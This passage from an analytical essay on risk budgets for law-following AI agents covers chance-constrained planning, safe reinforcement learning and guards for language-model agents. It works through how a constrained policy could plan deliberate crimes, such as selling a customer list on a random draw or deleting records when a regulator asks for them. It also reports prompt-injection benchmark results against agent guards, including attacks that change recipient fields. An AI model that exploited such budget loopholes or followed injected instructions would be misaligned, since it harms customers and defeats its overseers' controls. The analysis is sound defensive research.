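A limit that counts only the first violation does not restrict later ones. Suppose the ten-step agent takes its two doubtful acts first and finds out at once whether each was illegal. If either was, it then takes the doubtful act at every remaining step. The chance of at least one violation is still 9.75%, but the expected number rises from 0.1 to about 0.14. The owner can prevent this by limiting both quantities, since a second constraint is easy to add to a linear programme.

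### Why the best policy may toss a coin

If the limit in the ten-step example is 0.12, the agent may take the doubtful act at most 2.4 times on average. The best policy takes it twice for certain and a third time with probability 40%, for an expected reward of 14.8. An agent that never randomises can take it only twice and earns 14.

Ono and colleagues give an example with two routes. Route A costs 20 and has a 0.5% chance of failure, while route B costs 10 and has a 1.5% chance. Under a 1% limit, a driver who can't choose at random has to take A. Choosing by a fair coin toss lowers the expected cost to 15, with exactly a 1% chance of failure.

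An agent needs little randomisation to act optimally. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. With a single limit on violations, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Ono and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that picks a policy at random at the start and then keeps to it. With K constraints, it needs to choose among at most K + 1 policies.

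The gain from randomising varies widely. In one simulated route-planning problem with a 2% limit, Ono and colleagues cut the expected path length from 130.8 to 104.2 by choosing at random between a safe route and a shorter one that broke the limit. Across 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, randomising helped in only 37, and often by very little. In a simulated Mars landing with a 0.1% limit, it reduced the expected driving cost after landing by about 0.1% and raised the probability of failure from 0.016% to the limit.

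For a law-following agent, randomisation creates a worse problem than a poor trade-off, because a 1% limit allows the agent to do something flagrantly illegal with probability 1% if it otherwise stays entirely within the law. Both the probability of a violation and the expected number of violations are then 0.01.

Under such a limit, the best policy may even include a chance of knowingly breaking the law. In the ten-step example, with its original limit of 0.1, the agent might also have one chance to sell the firm's customer list, which is certainly illegal and earns 100 more than a lawful act. The best policy would then be to drop both doubtful acts and sell the list with probability 10%, which raises the expected reward from 14 to 20. This policy uses the whole allowance, which was meant for honest doubt about legality, on a 10% chance of a deliberate crime.

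Ono and colleagues notice the difficulty in the Mars case. If an operator has 1,000 landers and needs 999 to survive, it makes sense to send 849 to the safer site and 151 to the riskier one. With a single lander, the plan meets the limit only for an observer who has not seen the result of the coin toss. For anyone who knows the result, the landing may break the limit. A law-following agent always knows the result before it acts, so when the draw comes up "sell the list", it knows that it is about to break the law.

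The simplest remedy is to remove clearly illegal acts from the agent's options before optimising, as the first branch of O'Keefe's procedure in *Law-Following AI 1* does. The linear programme still works on the remaining options. The agent could still randomise among acts of doubtful legality, but a designer can prevent this by requiring a deterministic policy. According to Ono and colleagues, Dolgov and Durfee showed in 2005 how to find such a policy with a mixed-integer linear programme, which is generally much harder to solve than a linear programme.

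### How well learned policies keep to their limits

The guarantees so far assume that the agent can compute its expected cost. In realistic problems it has to estimate that cost from experience, so a policy that meets the limit in theory may exceed it in practice.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced an influential method for training neural networks under such limits. The method changes the policy in small steps. At each step it looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and meets the limit. If there is none, it ignores reward and only reduces the cost. In theory, every step is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, but computers can run only an approximation of the method, which Achiam and colleagues say satisfies them approximately.

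Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods, along with one that ignores costs, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times and counted it as safe on a task if the final policy's average cost per trial stayed below 25. Six of the eight methods did as follows:

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe at level 1 (of 8) | Safe at level 2 (of 8) | Safe at level 3 (of 8) | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
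|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier more responsively | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when costs exceed the limit | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of each policy change | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Subtracting the cost from the reward worked on easy tasks but mostly failed on hard ones, which fits the earlier finding that the same penalty produces very different risks in different situations. The Lagrangian method stayed within the limit on 23 of the 24 tasks, but it rarely earned the highest reward among the safe methods. Results also differed a good deal between training runs of the same method, so an average over ten runs may not describe the single agent that a firm deploys.

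A policy can have an average cost below 25 and still commit many violations. Wagner and colleagues therefore set the limit to zero and measured the share of trials with no violation on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tests. Constrained policy optimisation kept 77% to 100% of trials free of violations, depending on the task, but its reward, with unsafe trials counted as zero, was negative on five of the seven. The share was 45% to 86% for the Lagrangian method and 66% to 100% for Wagner and colleagues' own method, which had a positive reward on every task. Even with a limit of zero, their method had a violation in about a third of the trials on the harder tasks. They recommend adding safeguards when such a policy is deployed.

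In one of their tasks, which resembles a traffic law, a hopping robot must stay below a speed limit. The Lagrangian method's average cost there was 2.9, far below the usual cost limit of 25, yet 42% of trials contained a violation. Average costs can also differ much more than violation rates do. In a simulated racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), two Lagrangian agents with different training settings had average costs of 10.73 and 108.57, but their violation rates, measured on a subset of the trials, were 17.5% and 26.7%.

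Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit from zero to 15 for the older methods. This made those methods much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their rewards. Rewards rose modestly on the harder tasks.

*SGPC* (2026) reports that under Lagrangian methods the constrained quantity commonly swings around its limit during training, and that its own method mostly stays below the limit once it gets there. The ten-step example suggests one reason for the swings. With a multiplier of 39 the agent's best choice is ten doubtful acts, with 41 it is none, and no multiplier makes it settle on two.

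Some researchers place a filter between the agent and the world to block unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, with no loss of performance compared with standard constrained methods. But a filter needs a reliable test of what is unsafe, such as the distance to a wall, and an unsettled point of consumer law doesn't provide one. The furniture agent would also have to learn the law in a simulation rather than by trial and error on real customers, because each mistake with a customer could be a real violation and nobody may ever tell the agent about it.

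A simulation can also help limit the probability of a violation directly. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for spacecraft. They simulate many flights under the current policy and rank them from safest to least safe, according to how close each comes to breaking a constraint or how far it exceeds the limit. With 1,000 flights and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the 990th flight must still satisfy the constraint. Training penalises policies that fail this test. Chaudhary and colleagues stress that the guarantee is empirical and depends on how faithful the simulator is. They can build theirs from the physics of flight, whereas the furniture firm would need one that predicts court decisions.

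## How a budget changes as the agent acts

The limits described so far apply to a whole plan before the agent has acted. Once the agent has acted, it may have used part of the budget. It then needs to know how much is left, which depends on what counts as using the budget.

### Charging for risks or for violations

A *risk ledger* deducts each act's probability of being illegal, however the act turns out. An *outcome ledger* deducts only actual violations.

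Suppose the owner gives the furniture agent either a risk ledger of 10% for the quarter or an outcome ledger of one violation. The agent then charges a cancellation fee that it estimates has an 8% chance of being illegal. The risk ledger falls to 2% immediately and stays there even if a court later upholds the fee. The outcome ledger falls from one to zero only if the fee turns out to be illegal.

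An outcome ledger requires no probability estimates, but the agent rarely learns which of its acts were illegal. Doubtful acts also do not reduce the balance until one of them proves illegal, which is too late to limit the risk. Worse, a balance of one violation lets the agent break the law once on purpose. A risk ledger therefore suits a law-following agent better, if the agent's probability estimates are reasonably accurate.

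### Two acts under one limit

Suppose the limit Δ on the probability of any violation is 10%, and the agent's first act has an 8% chance of being illegal. Let p be the probability that the second act is illegal if the first was legal. The limit requires

1 − 0.92 × (1 − p) ≤ 0.10,

so p can be at most 2.17%. In general, after a first risk of r, the limit for the rest of the plan is (Δ − r)/(1 − r). The union bound gives a slightly stricter answer, 10% − 8% = 2%. For longer sequences, *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) compounds the risks in the same way, by multiplying together the chances that each act goes well.

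The agent can use this formula without knowing whether its first act was legal. If the first act was illegal, at least one violation has already occurred, and the second act cannot change that. The formula also correctly handles doubts that the two acts share. If both acts are fees under the same clause, the second is legal whenever the first is, so p is zero. Adding the two risks would count the same 8% twice and rule out the second fee.

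An agent can exceed its risk budget if it makes a new plan after its first act. Many control systems replan at every step to take account of new information, a technique called *model predictive control*. If the new plan resets the limit to 10%, the second act may carry a 10% risk. Combined with the first act's 8% risk, the total becomes 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or 17.2%, even though each plan stays within its own limit. After ten plans that each use their full 10%, the chance of at least one violation is 65%.

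In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) wrote that they knew of no model predictive controller for uncertain systems that explicitly guaranteed a limit on the risk of a whole mission. They also warned that engineers use the term "joint chance constraint" in different ways. It can cover all the constraints at a single step, all the steps of a mission, or only the steps the controller currently looks ahead. Anyone buying an agent with a 1% joint constraint should ask which of these the seller means.

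### Planning with one extra bit

*Dynamic programming* avoids the reset by working out in advance what to do in every possible state. It starts at the last step, finds the best act in each state, then works backwards, using the values it has already calculated for later states.

The state must include everything about the past that still matters to the agent's decisions. Under a joint chance constraint, only the first violation counts, and an ordinary state does not record whether one has already happened. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most earlier work uses approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving the problem directly. Wang and Gros found an exact method, but they had to add a function to the state, which makes the calculation much harder.

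Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, showed that one bit is enough. The bit starts at 1, switches to 0 at the first violation and never switches back. It is the same flag that allows a constrained Markov decision process to count only the first violation. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a multiplier λ, and add a reward of λ to every trajectory that ends with the bit still at 1.
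2. Work backwards to find the best policy for that λ.
3. Calculate the policy's probability of a violation. If it is above the limit, raise λ, and otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible values each time, and finally choose at random between the two policies on either side of the limit.

Take the ten-step example again, in which a doubtful act earns 3 instead of 1 and has a 5% chance of being illegal. Suppose the agent finds out at once whether an act was illegal, and let λ be 55. At each step, a doubtful act earns 2 more but carries a 5% chance of losing whatever a clean record is still worth:

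| Step | Value of a clean record | Expected loss from a doubtful act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 2.75 | Lawful |
| 9 | 53 | 2.65 | Lawful |
| 8 to 4 | 51 down to 43 | 2.55 down to 2.15 | Lawful |
| 3 | 41 | 2.05 | Lawful |
| 2 | 39 | 1.95 | Doubtful |
| 1 | 37.05 | 1.85 | Doubtful |

The agent takes two doubtful acts and then eight lawful ones, and its overall chance of a violation is 9.75%. If λ were 53, it would plan three doubtful acts, and the chance would be 14.3%.

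When the permitted risk is large, the exact method leaves much less of it unused than the union bound. In one of Schmid and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle was allowed up to a 40% probability of entering a forbidden area. The exact policy achieved an objective value of 4,122 (lower is better), compared with 5,822 for a planner based on the union bound.

But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated search for λ with two linear programmes. They approximated a vehicle's surroundings by a grid of 121 positions and required it to stay safe with a probability of 90%. On the grid, the optimal policy was exactly 90% safe and had a cost of 3.63, while the safest possible policy was 94.7% safe and had a cost of 11.87. When they simulated the vehicle's continuous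 movement, the optimal policy was only 86.35% safe. Even this small problem took 391 seconds to solve.

### After the first violation

The table covers only an agent with a clean record. Once the bit is 0, the agent has lost λ for good, and it takes the doubtful act at every remaining step, as it did under the earlier limit that counted only the first violation. This policy has an expected reward of 15.56. An agent that took the same two doubtful acts and then only lawful ones, regardless of its record, would earn 14. The extra 1.56 comes entirely from trajectories on which the agent has already broken the law.

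This is also why the agent takes the doubtful acts first. A clean record is worth 2 less for each additional step remaining, because an agent that has lost it can earn 3 instead of 1 at that step. If a violation is going to happen, the agent does better if it happens early.

Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2023 simulations. A vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with a probability of 90%, although crossing the area could lower its costs. The older planner, based on the union bound, adds a penalty for every step inside the area, so a vehicle that entered left as quickly as possible. The new planner adds the penalty only once, so the vehicle continued through the area. This reduced the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

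In another simulation, each planner tried to catch as many fish as possible over 100 periods while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock would never fall below 13 units, a level from which it would almost never recover. The new planner fished harder early on and tried to catch whatever was left when the stock was in serious danger. The older planner held back until near the end, then deliberately depleted the stock. The new planner caught 130.13 units in total and the older one caught 121.69. Penalizing every period of violation therefore changed when the planner depleted the stock but did not remove the incentive to deplete it.

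Schmid and colleagues conclude that such policies may be "controversial" for many applications. They say the method is tailored to tasks that repeatedly restart from the same position and in which a constraint becomes redundant once it has been violated. Legal prohibitions rarely become redundant after a violation. For example, a firm that has charged one customer an illegal fee is still forbidden to charge it to the next.

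### A certain violation in a rare situation

A joint limit also lets the agent plan a deliberate violation, as long as the occasion for it is unlikely. Suppose the furniture agent has a 1% limit for the year, and there is a 0.5% chance that a regulator will demand records that expose the firm to a heavy fine. If that happens, the agent plans to delete the records, which is certainly illegal. This adds 0.5% × 100% = 0.5% to the plan's total risk, so the rest of the year's work can still carry a risk of about 0.5%. The deletion is part of the best plan whenever it saves the firm more than having no violations is worth at that point.

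Requiring a deterministic policy stops the agent from selling the customer list on a random draw, but it does not prevent this plan, because the chance event here is the regulator's demand. The 1% limit applies to the risk for the whole year, as assessed at the start, so it does not forbid the deletion once the demand arrives.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle in at least 60% of runs, using as little energy as possible. Failing to arrive counted as a violation. Under the standard method, the robot took a long, careful route in runs where it headed for the target. In many of the other runs it hardly moved, because abandoning the delivery saved energy.

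They changed the objective so that the energy used in failed runs no longer counts. On its own this would create a new bad incentive, since the planner could lower its score by turning expensive deliveries into failures. They therefore let the planner leave expensive successful runs out of the count too, as long as the successful runs that it does count make up at least 60% of all runs. These were the average energy costs in four settings:

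| Setting | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Obstacle with a gap | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Scattered balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

Failed runs now use much more energy because the robot tries to reach its goal and fails only when a risky manoeuvre near an obstacle goes wrong. Successful runs used less energy than before in every setting. The average over all runs rose, for example from 9.46 to 11.39 in the setting with a gap, because the robot no longer saves energy by giving up.

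The method requires more computation because the state must also include the energy used so far. That gave 562,500 states, and solving the problem for one value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds. Schmid and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which took 91 to 132 minutes and gave worse results in three of the four settings.

For a law-following agent, the equivalent would be to give it no credit for profits from a trajectory that contains a violation. This would remove the reward for giving up on legality, but after a first violation the agent would have no reason either to obey the law or to break it again, because nothing it did would affect its score.

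### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, put the remaining budget itself into the state. The name is short for "safety augmented". Leaving out discounting, the budget z starts at d and falls by the safety cost of each action:

z_{t+1} = z_t − cost of the action at step t.

If z falls below zero, the agent incurs an infinite cost. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one, not just on average. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be good enough.

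A computer cannot learn from an infinite penalty, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. The solution approaches the ideal one as the penalty grows, but the guarantee is only approximate for any finite penalty, because an agent that stood to gain enough could still choose to exceed its risk budget.

The method adds little computation, since the state grows by only one number per constraint. It modifies the simulated environment rather than the learning algorithm, so developers can combine it with almost any algorithm. Sootla and colleagues report that it can outperform leading alternatives when satisfying the constraint is very important. They also found that a policy trained with one budget can work with others, and that an agent trained with randomly chosen starting budgets can learn one policy for a range of budgets. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*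 (2022), finds that adjusting the starting budget automatically during training can reduce violations while the agent is still learning.

How this applies to a law-following agent depends on what the designer counts against the budget. If each actual violation uses one unit, the remaining budget is an outcome ledger and has the weaknesses described above.

If each act instead costs its own probability of being illegal, given what the agent knows at the time, the remaining budget is a risk ledger. That prevents both the planned violation in a rare situation and the loss of restraint after a first violation:

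- With a budget of 1%, the agent can never delete the records, because the act would cost 100% however unlikely the regulator's demand was.
- A first violation does not free the agent, because its later acts still draw on the same balance.

The probabilities along each trajectory then sum to at most 1%. The expected number of violations is therefore at most 0.01, and so is the probability of any violation. The agent also knows the charge before it acts, so a simple check can refuse any act whose charge exceeds the remaining balance, without relying on a finite penalty to discourage it.

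Giving each trajectory its own budget makes the agent more cautious. In the ten-step example with a budget of 10%, the agent takes two doubtful acts and earns 14 rather than 15.56. If a trajectory offers no doubtful opportunity, its budget goes unused, whereas a joint limit would let the agent plan to take more risk in difficult trajectories. Shared doubts also use up more of the budget, unless the designer adjusts the charges for them.

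### Execution risk in the RAO* planner

RAO* is a planning algorithm for agents that cannot fully observe their situation. It works with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. This suits the furniture agent, which often does not know whether a customer gave consent or whether a licence is valid.

The planner keeps track of *execution risk*, the probability of a violation from the present moment to the end of the plan. If the immediate risk is r, the execution risk is

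r + (1 − r) × (average execution risk of the situations that may follow).

In the two-act example this is 8% + 92% × 2.17%, or 10%. After the first act, the agent carries forward a limit of 2.17% instead of starting again with 10%. Tracking execution risk therefore keeps the budget from being reset unnoticed, as long as the agent keeps the remaining limit when it replans.

The formula does not prevent a planned violation in a rare situation, because it averages over what may happen next. If there is a 2% chance that a regulator's demand follows the first act, the agent may plan to break the law with certainty in that case, provided that everything else it does is safe enough to keep the average within 2.17%.

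To save time, RAO* builds its plan gradually and discards branches that look too risky. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) called it the leading method for such problems, but noted that RAO* does not always find the best plan and gives no bound on how much worse its plan may be. The paper also mentioned a self-driving car application, which had to assume that the probabilities of other vehicles' actions were known.

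*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that the test for discarding branches checks only a necessary condition, so an action can pass it and still break the limit. The danger is greatest when the planner runs out of time. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which the limit is 2/3 and the planner stops early, picking a plan with an estimated risk of 1/4. That figure relies on an optimistic estimate for a relevant state the planner has not yet explored. An agent that has to answer a customer within seconds would need estimates that err on the side of overstating the risk.

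### Limits that apply in every situation

A planner can rule out planned violations by limiting the risk in each situation separately, instead of averaging over all of them. *Vulcan* (2018), a planner for large problems, does something similar. It combines the risks of the acts along each sequence of states the agent might pass through, and sets a local limit on that combined risk. If the plan meets all the local limits, it also meets the overall limit. Vulcan samples possible futures at random because a large problem has too many sequences to check them all.

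A law-following agent should include the act it is about to take in the check. An act that is certain to break the law then fails the check in every situation, including the 0.5% case with the regulator. As with a risk ledger, the agent can no longer offset a high risk in one situation with a low risk in another.

Another version limits only future risk, so the rest of the plan may carry at most a 1% chance of a violation, whatever has happened so far. This also rules out deleting the records, and it still restrains an agent that has already broken the law. But if the agent makes a new plan after each act and checks only this limit, the budget resets every time, as in the two-act example. The agent therefore also needs a record of the risk it has already taken.

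Such a limit may also be impossible to meet. If the regulator's order is ambiguous, handing over the records might breach the customers' privacy and withholding them might breach the order. When each option has a 5% chance of being illegal, a 1% limit forbids both, even if the agent has taken no risks all year.

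## Risk budgets in systems that guard language-model agents

The planners described so far choose the agent's policy using a model of what each act may lead to. An agent built on a language model usually has neither such a planner nor such a model. It reads its instructions, picks a tool such as email or a payment service, and writes the details of the call itself. Developers therefore often place a separate program, a *guard*, between the agent and its tools. The guard examines each proposed call before it runs and can block it.

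A guard that checks each call in isolation has the same weakness as a per-act threshold. Several recent systems try to consider more than one call at a time, but they limit different things, some of which are not probabilities. Many of their designers worry about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions, for example by hiding text in an invoice that tells it to pay a different account.

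### A shared budget of cost units

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a guard called TAS that gives each run a budget of 20 cost units. Part of a call's cost comes from fixed rules. These sort the call into one of four risk levels according to the words in the tool's name and arguments, with base costs of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12. They then multiply the base cost by further factors:

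- 0.8 if the call only reads data, 1.3 if it writes data, 1.8 if it sends something over the network and 2.2 if it can't be undone
- 1.8 if it goes to someone outside the organisation
- up to 2.5 if it contains personal data or passwords

Words such as "payment" or "admin" in a tool's name can add up to 2 units. A language model also scores the call in context, and the guard combines the two scores.

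A search uses 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 units, under the rules alone, so fifty searches would use up the budget. A call to the "send_email" tool counts as critical because both "send" and "email" are on the list of dangerous words. Emailing someone outside the firm uses at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or 38.9 units, nearly twice the budget. Unless the language model's score lowers that figure, the furniture agent could never answer a customer.

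The agent might carry out the same action in many ways, some of them riskier than others. The guard therefore generates 200 candidate outputs for the proposed action, scores each one and sorts them from cheapest to costliest. Its tail measure is a weighted average of the 190th to the 200th:

M = w_190 × c_190 + … + w_200 × c_200.

Here c_k is the cost of the output in place k. The weights w_k sum to 1 and are proportional to e^(k/200). The largest weight is only about 5% larger than the smallest, so M is close to a plain average of the eleven worst outputs.

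Suppose 195 of the outputs cost 1 unit and five cost 30. The average over all 200 is 1.7 units, which hides the danger, while M is 14.4. The guard compares M with the remaining budget:

- If M is below the remaining budget, the guard allows the call.
- If M equals the remaining budget, the guard allows the call and then ends the run.
- If M is above the remaining budget, the guard refuses the call, goes back to the state before it and has the agent try another action. After a few failed attempts (three, for example), it returns a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

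After an allowed call, the guard deducts the cost of the agent's actual output, which in this example is usually 1 unit. The agent could therefore take the same action six times as the remaining budget falls from 20 to 15, with a 2.5% chance of the 30-unit output each time. The chance of at least one such output is about 14%, and a single one costs more than the whole budget. So a budget of 20 units does not guarantee a limit on either the probability of a violation or the total cost, and Pan and colleagues do not prove a bound on that probability. They chose 20 by trying values from 5 to 10,000 to find a good balance between safety and usefulness. An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of a violation has no way to translate that limit into a budget in cost units.

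Pan and colleagues tested the guard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's prompt, and in an indirect attack it is in material that the agent retrieves. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, TAS | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 43.50% | 45.50% | 13.95% |
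| Qwen2-72B | 94.50% | 48.35% | 23.75% | 17.05% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% | 40.35% | 62.00% | 45.65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 48.40% | 63.15% | 42.25% |

Among the four rival defences, paraphrasing the prompt worked best against direct attacks on Llama3-70B, but it reduced the attacks' success rate only to 71.25%. Most of the guard's improvement depends on the shared budget, since the success rate went back up to 87.75% without it. When a plain average replaced the tail measure, the success rate was 69.75%. In the absence of attacks, agents across the four models completed about as many tasks with the guard as without it (63.6% and 61.8%), but they needed 2.34 times as much computation with it.

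On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the guard cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.51% to 3.93%. Pan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 36.68% there, but this figure equals the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, so it does not show how often the guard wrongly flagged harmless cases. The undefended agent, which flags nothing, scores 43.26% on the same measure.

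### Limits learned from past runs

*Conformal risk control* lets the owner start from a chosen failure rate instead. It needs a score, not necessarily a probability, that ranks cases from safe to risky. Past cases with known outcomes are then used to set the score above which the guard steps in.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this method to an agent's whole run, from the user's request to the final answer. For a target rate α, the basic procedure is:

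1. Collect n past runs and determine which of them failed at any step.
2. Give each run a risk score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the failed runs that score low enough for the guard to accept them. Call this number k.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With a target of 1%, k can be at most 9 for 999 past runs and must be zero for 99. With fewer than 99 runs, no threshold qualifies, because 1/(n + 1) alone is more than 1%.

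Opoku and Banahene prove that the probability of the guard accepting a failed run is then at most α, plus a small error from trying only a finite list of thresholds. The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the past runs and the next one would not change any probability. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, so ten acts under one cancellation clause don't violate the assumption if they belong to the same run. But a new kind of attack does violate it, and a new consumer law could too.

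The score for a whole run combines the scores S_1, …, S_T of its steps by a formula called *noisy-or*:

S = 1 − (1 − S_1) × (1 − S_2) × … × (1 − S_T).

This is the formula for the probability of at least one violation among independent acts. Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.40. The steps are rarely independent, so 0.40 may be a poor estimate of the probability of failure, but the guarantee does not depend on the score's accuracy. A score that ranks runs badly only makes the guard intervene more often.

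Their most realistic test used a simple program with no paid language-model service. The program retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset, sometimes used a counting tool, and then answered. Halfway through, the tasks became harder and the retrieval worse. The target rate for accepting failed runs was 8%. A guard that scored only the final answer accepted them 35.5% of the time. Scoring the whole run with a threshold fixed before the change lowered this to 22.9%, still nearly three times the target, as can happen when exchangeability fails. The full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones and is stricter when there are few of them, lowered it to 5.5%.

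To do so, it intervened in 86.4% of the harder runs. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the guard accepts and that fail, so a guard can meet the target by accepting very few runs. If the 5.5% is measured this way, as the definition implies, about 40% of the runs it accepted failed.

Opoku and Banahene also give a bound for changing conditions, which adds a term for how much current runs differ from past ones. This term must be estimated. In one test, the estimated margin, including an allowance for limited data, had a median of 0.675, more than eight times the target, and they treat it as a warning rather than a certificate. They also add an alarm that can stop a run early. It tracks a number that grows when the observed risk is above the target, and it goes off when that number reaches 1/δ. While the risk is acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ, which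 limits false alarms but not missed failures.

The furniture firm would have to decide what counts as a run. If each task is a run, a 1% target allows one accepted failure per hundred tasks on average. If the firm wants at most a 1% chance of a violation in a month, each run has to be a month, and calibration would take at least 99 audited months.

### How one rule can use up the whole allowance

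A guard can keep its overall failure rate low and still give no protection against the most harmful kind of failure. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) demonstrates this with the separate fields of a tool call. When an agent sends an email, text from a web page may properly influence the body but should never determine the recipient. The paper gives each field a role, such as content, credential (a password, for example) or target (the person or account that the action reaches). A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intention.

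Let p_r be the share of fields that have role r, and let V_r be the share of those fields that are in violation and still get past the guard. The overall rate is the sum of p_r × V_r over all roles. If the overall rate is at most α, then for any single role

V_r ≤ α/p_r,

and V_r can reach this bound if every violation falls in that role. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a 1% overall limit allows about 8% of target fields to be in violation.

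The gap was extreme on the InjecAgent benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Under a 10% limit on the overall violation rate, the guard's rate was 2.9%, but it let through every target field that an attacker had changed. These violations hardly affected the average because there were so many harmless fields. When Rahman and colleagues gave each role its own limit, the guard let through none of the attacked target fields.

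Tightening the overall limit is a poor substitute for separate limits, because a guard that measures only the overall violation rate cannot distinguish violations in recipients from violations in harmless text. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% for target fields, it would have to keep the overall rate below 1% × 12%, or 0.12%, and block more fields of every kind even when nobody is attacking a target field. Separate limits avoid this by applying the conformal procedure to each role separately, where n is now the number of past fields in that role.

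But agents completed fewer tasks with the separate limits. In replays of recorded runs across six models, agents without a defence completed 35.1% of tasks. With separate limits, they completed 9.9% if the guard rejected every call it flagged, and 25.2% if it restored flagged fields to trusted values. The guard also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. Because the runs were replayed, the agents had no chance to find another way after a refusal.

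Rare roles are even harder to certify. Each calibration set had between 0 and 22 credential fields, but a 1% limit requires 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the group. No credential violations got through in their tests, but the certificate covers only the group's average, so the violation rate for credentials alone could still exceed the limit.

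The same arithmetic applies to laws. If the furniture agent's hundred doubtful acts are allowed an average violation risk of 1%, the ten contract acts can each carry a 10% risk as long as the other ninety carry none. The agent's care with photographs doesn't help the customers who pay unlawful fees. This is a strong reason to set separate limits for different laws, as St. Jules suggested, but a law that the agent rarely encounters will have too few past cases, as the credential fields do.

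### A worst-case probability without independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) comes closest to a joint chance constraint. Before each tool call, its guard computes the highest probability that the call leads to an unsafe state, given what the agent has done so far, and blocks the call if that probability is above a limit.

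The calculation starts from a rule for each tool and probabilities for basic facts, such as a classifier's estimate that a file is confidential. In the main example, the agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and is about to send the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being confidential and file B a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

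- If all three facts are independent, the redacted file is still confidential with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The merged file is confidential with probability 1 − 0.91 × 0.8, or 27.2%.
- In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is confidential, which raises the 9% to 10%. The merged file's two possible sources of confidential data might also never coincide, so the probabilities add up to 30%.

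A guard that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more stops the email if it uses the worst-case calculation, but lets it through if it assumes independence. The two calculations can differ by much more. If an agent redacts a file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time, the chance that both attempts fail is 1% if the failures are independent. But the tool may miss the same detail both times, so that the second attempt fails whenever the first does, and then the chance is 10%.

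For longer runs, an exact answer requires a variable for every combination of facts, the same obstacle that planners face with joint constraints. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a relaxation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its result is never below the true worst case, but it can be too high, and the guard then blocks some calls unnecessarily.

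A test on recorded agent runs compared this method with the exact calculation, leaving out runs too complex for an exact answer. With a limit of 20%, the method blocked every command-line run that the exact calculation would block, and no others. A sampling method that assumed independence caught 60% of those runs, and one that turned each probability into a yes or no caught 72%. The new method took about 0.2 seconds per command-line run on average. But the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates were random numbers, so the test measures agreement with the exact calculation, not how often an agent leaks real files.

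Assuming independence can also make a guard too strict. In a version of the test where all input files were positively correlated, 39% of the runs that the sampling method blocked at the 20% limit were acceptable. The new method can use information about correlations, and only 2% of the runs it blocked were acceptable.

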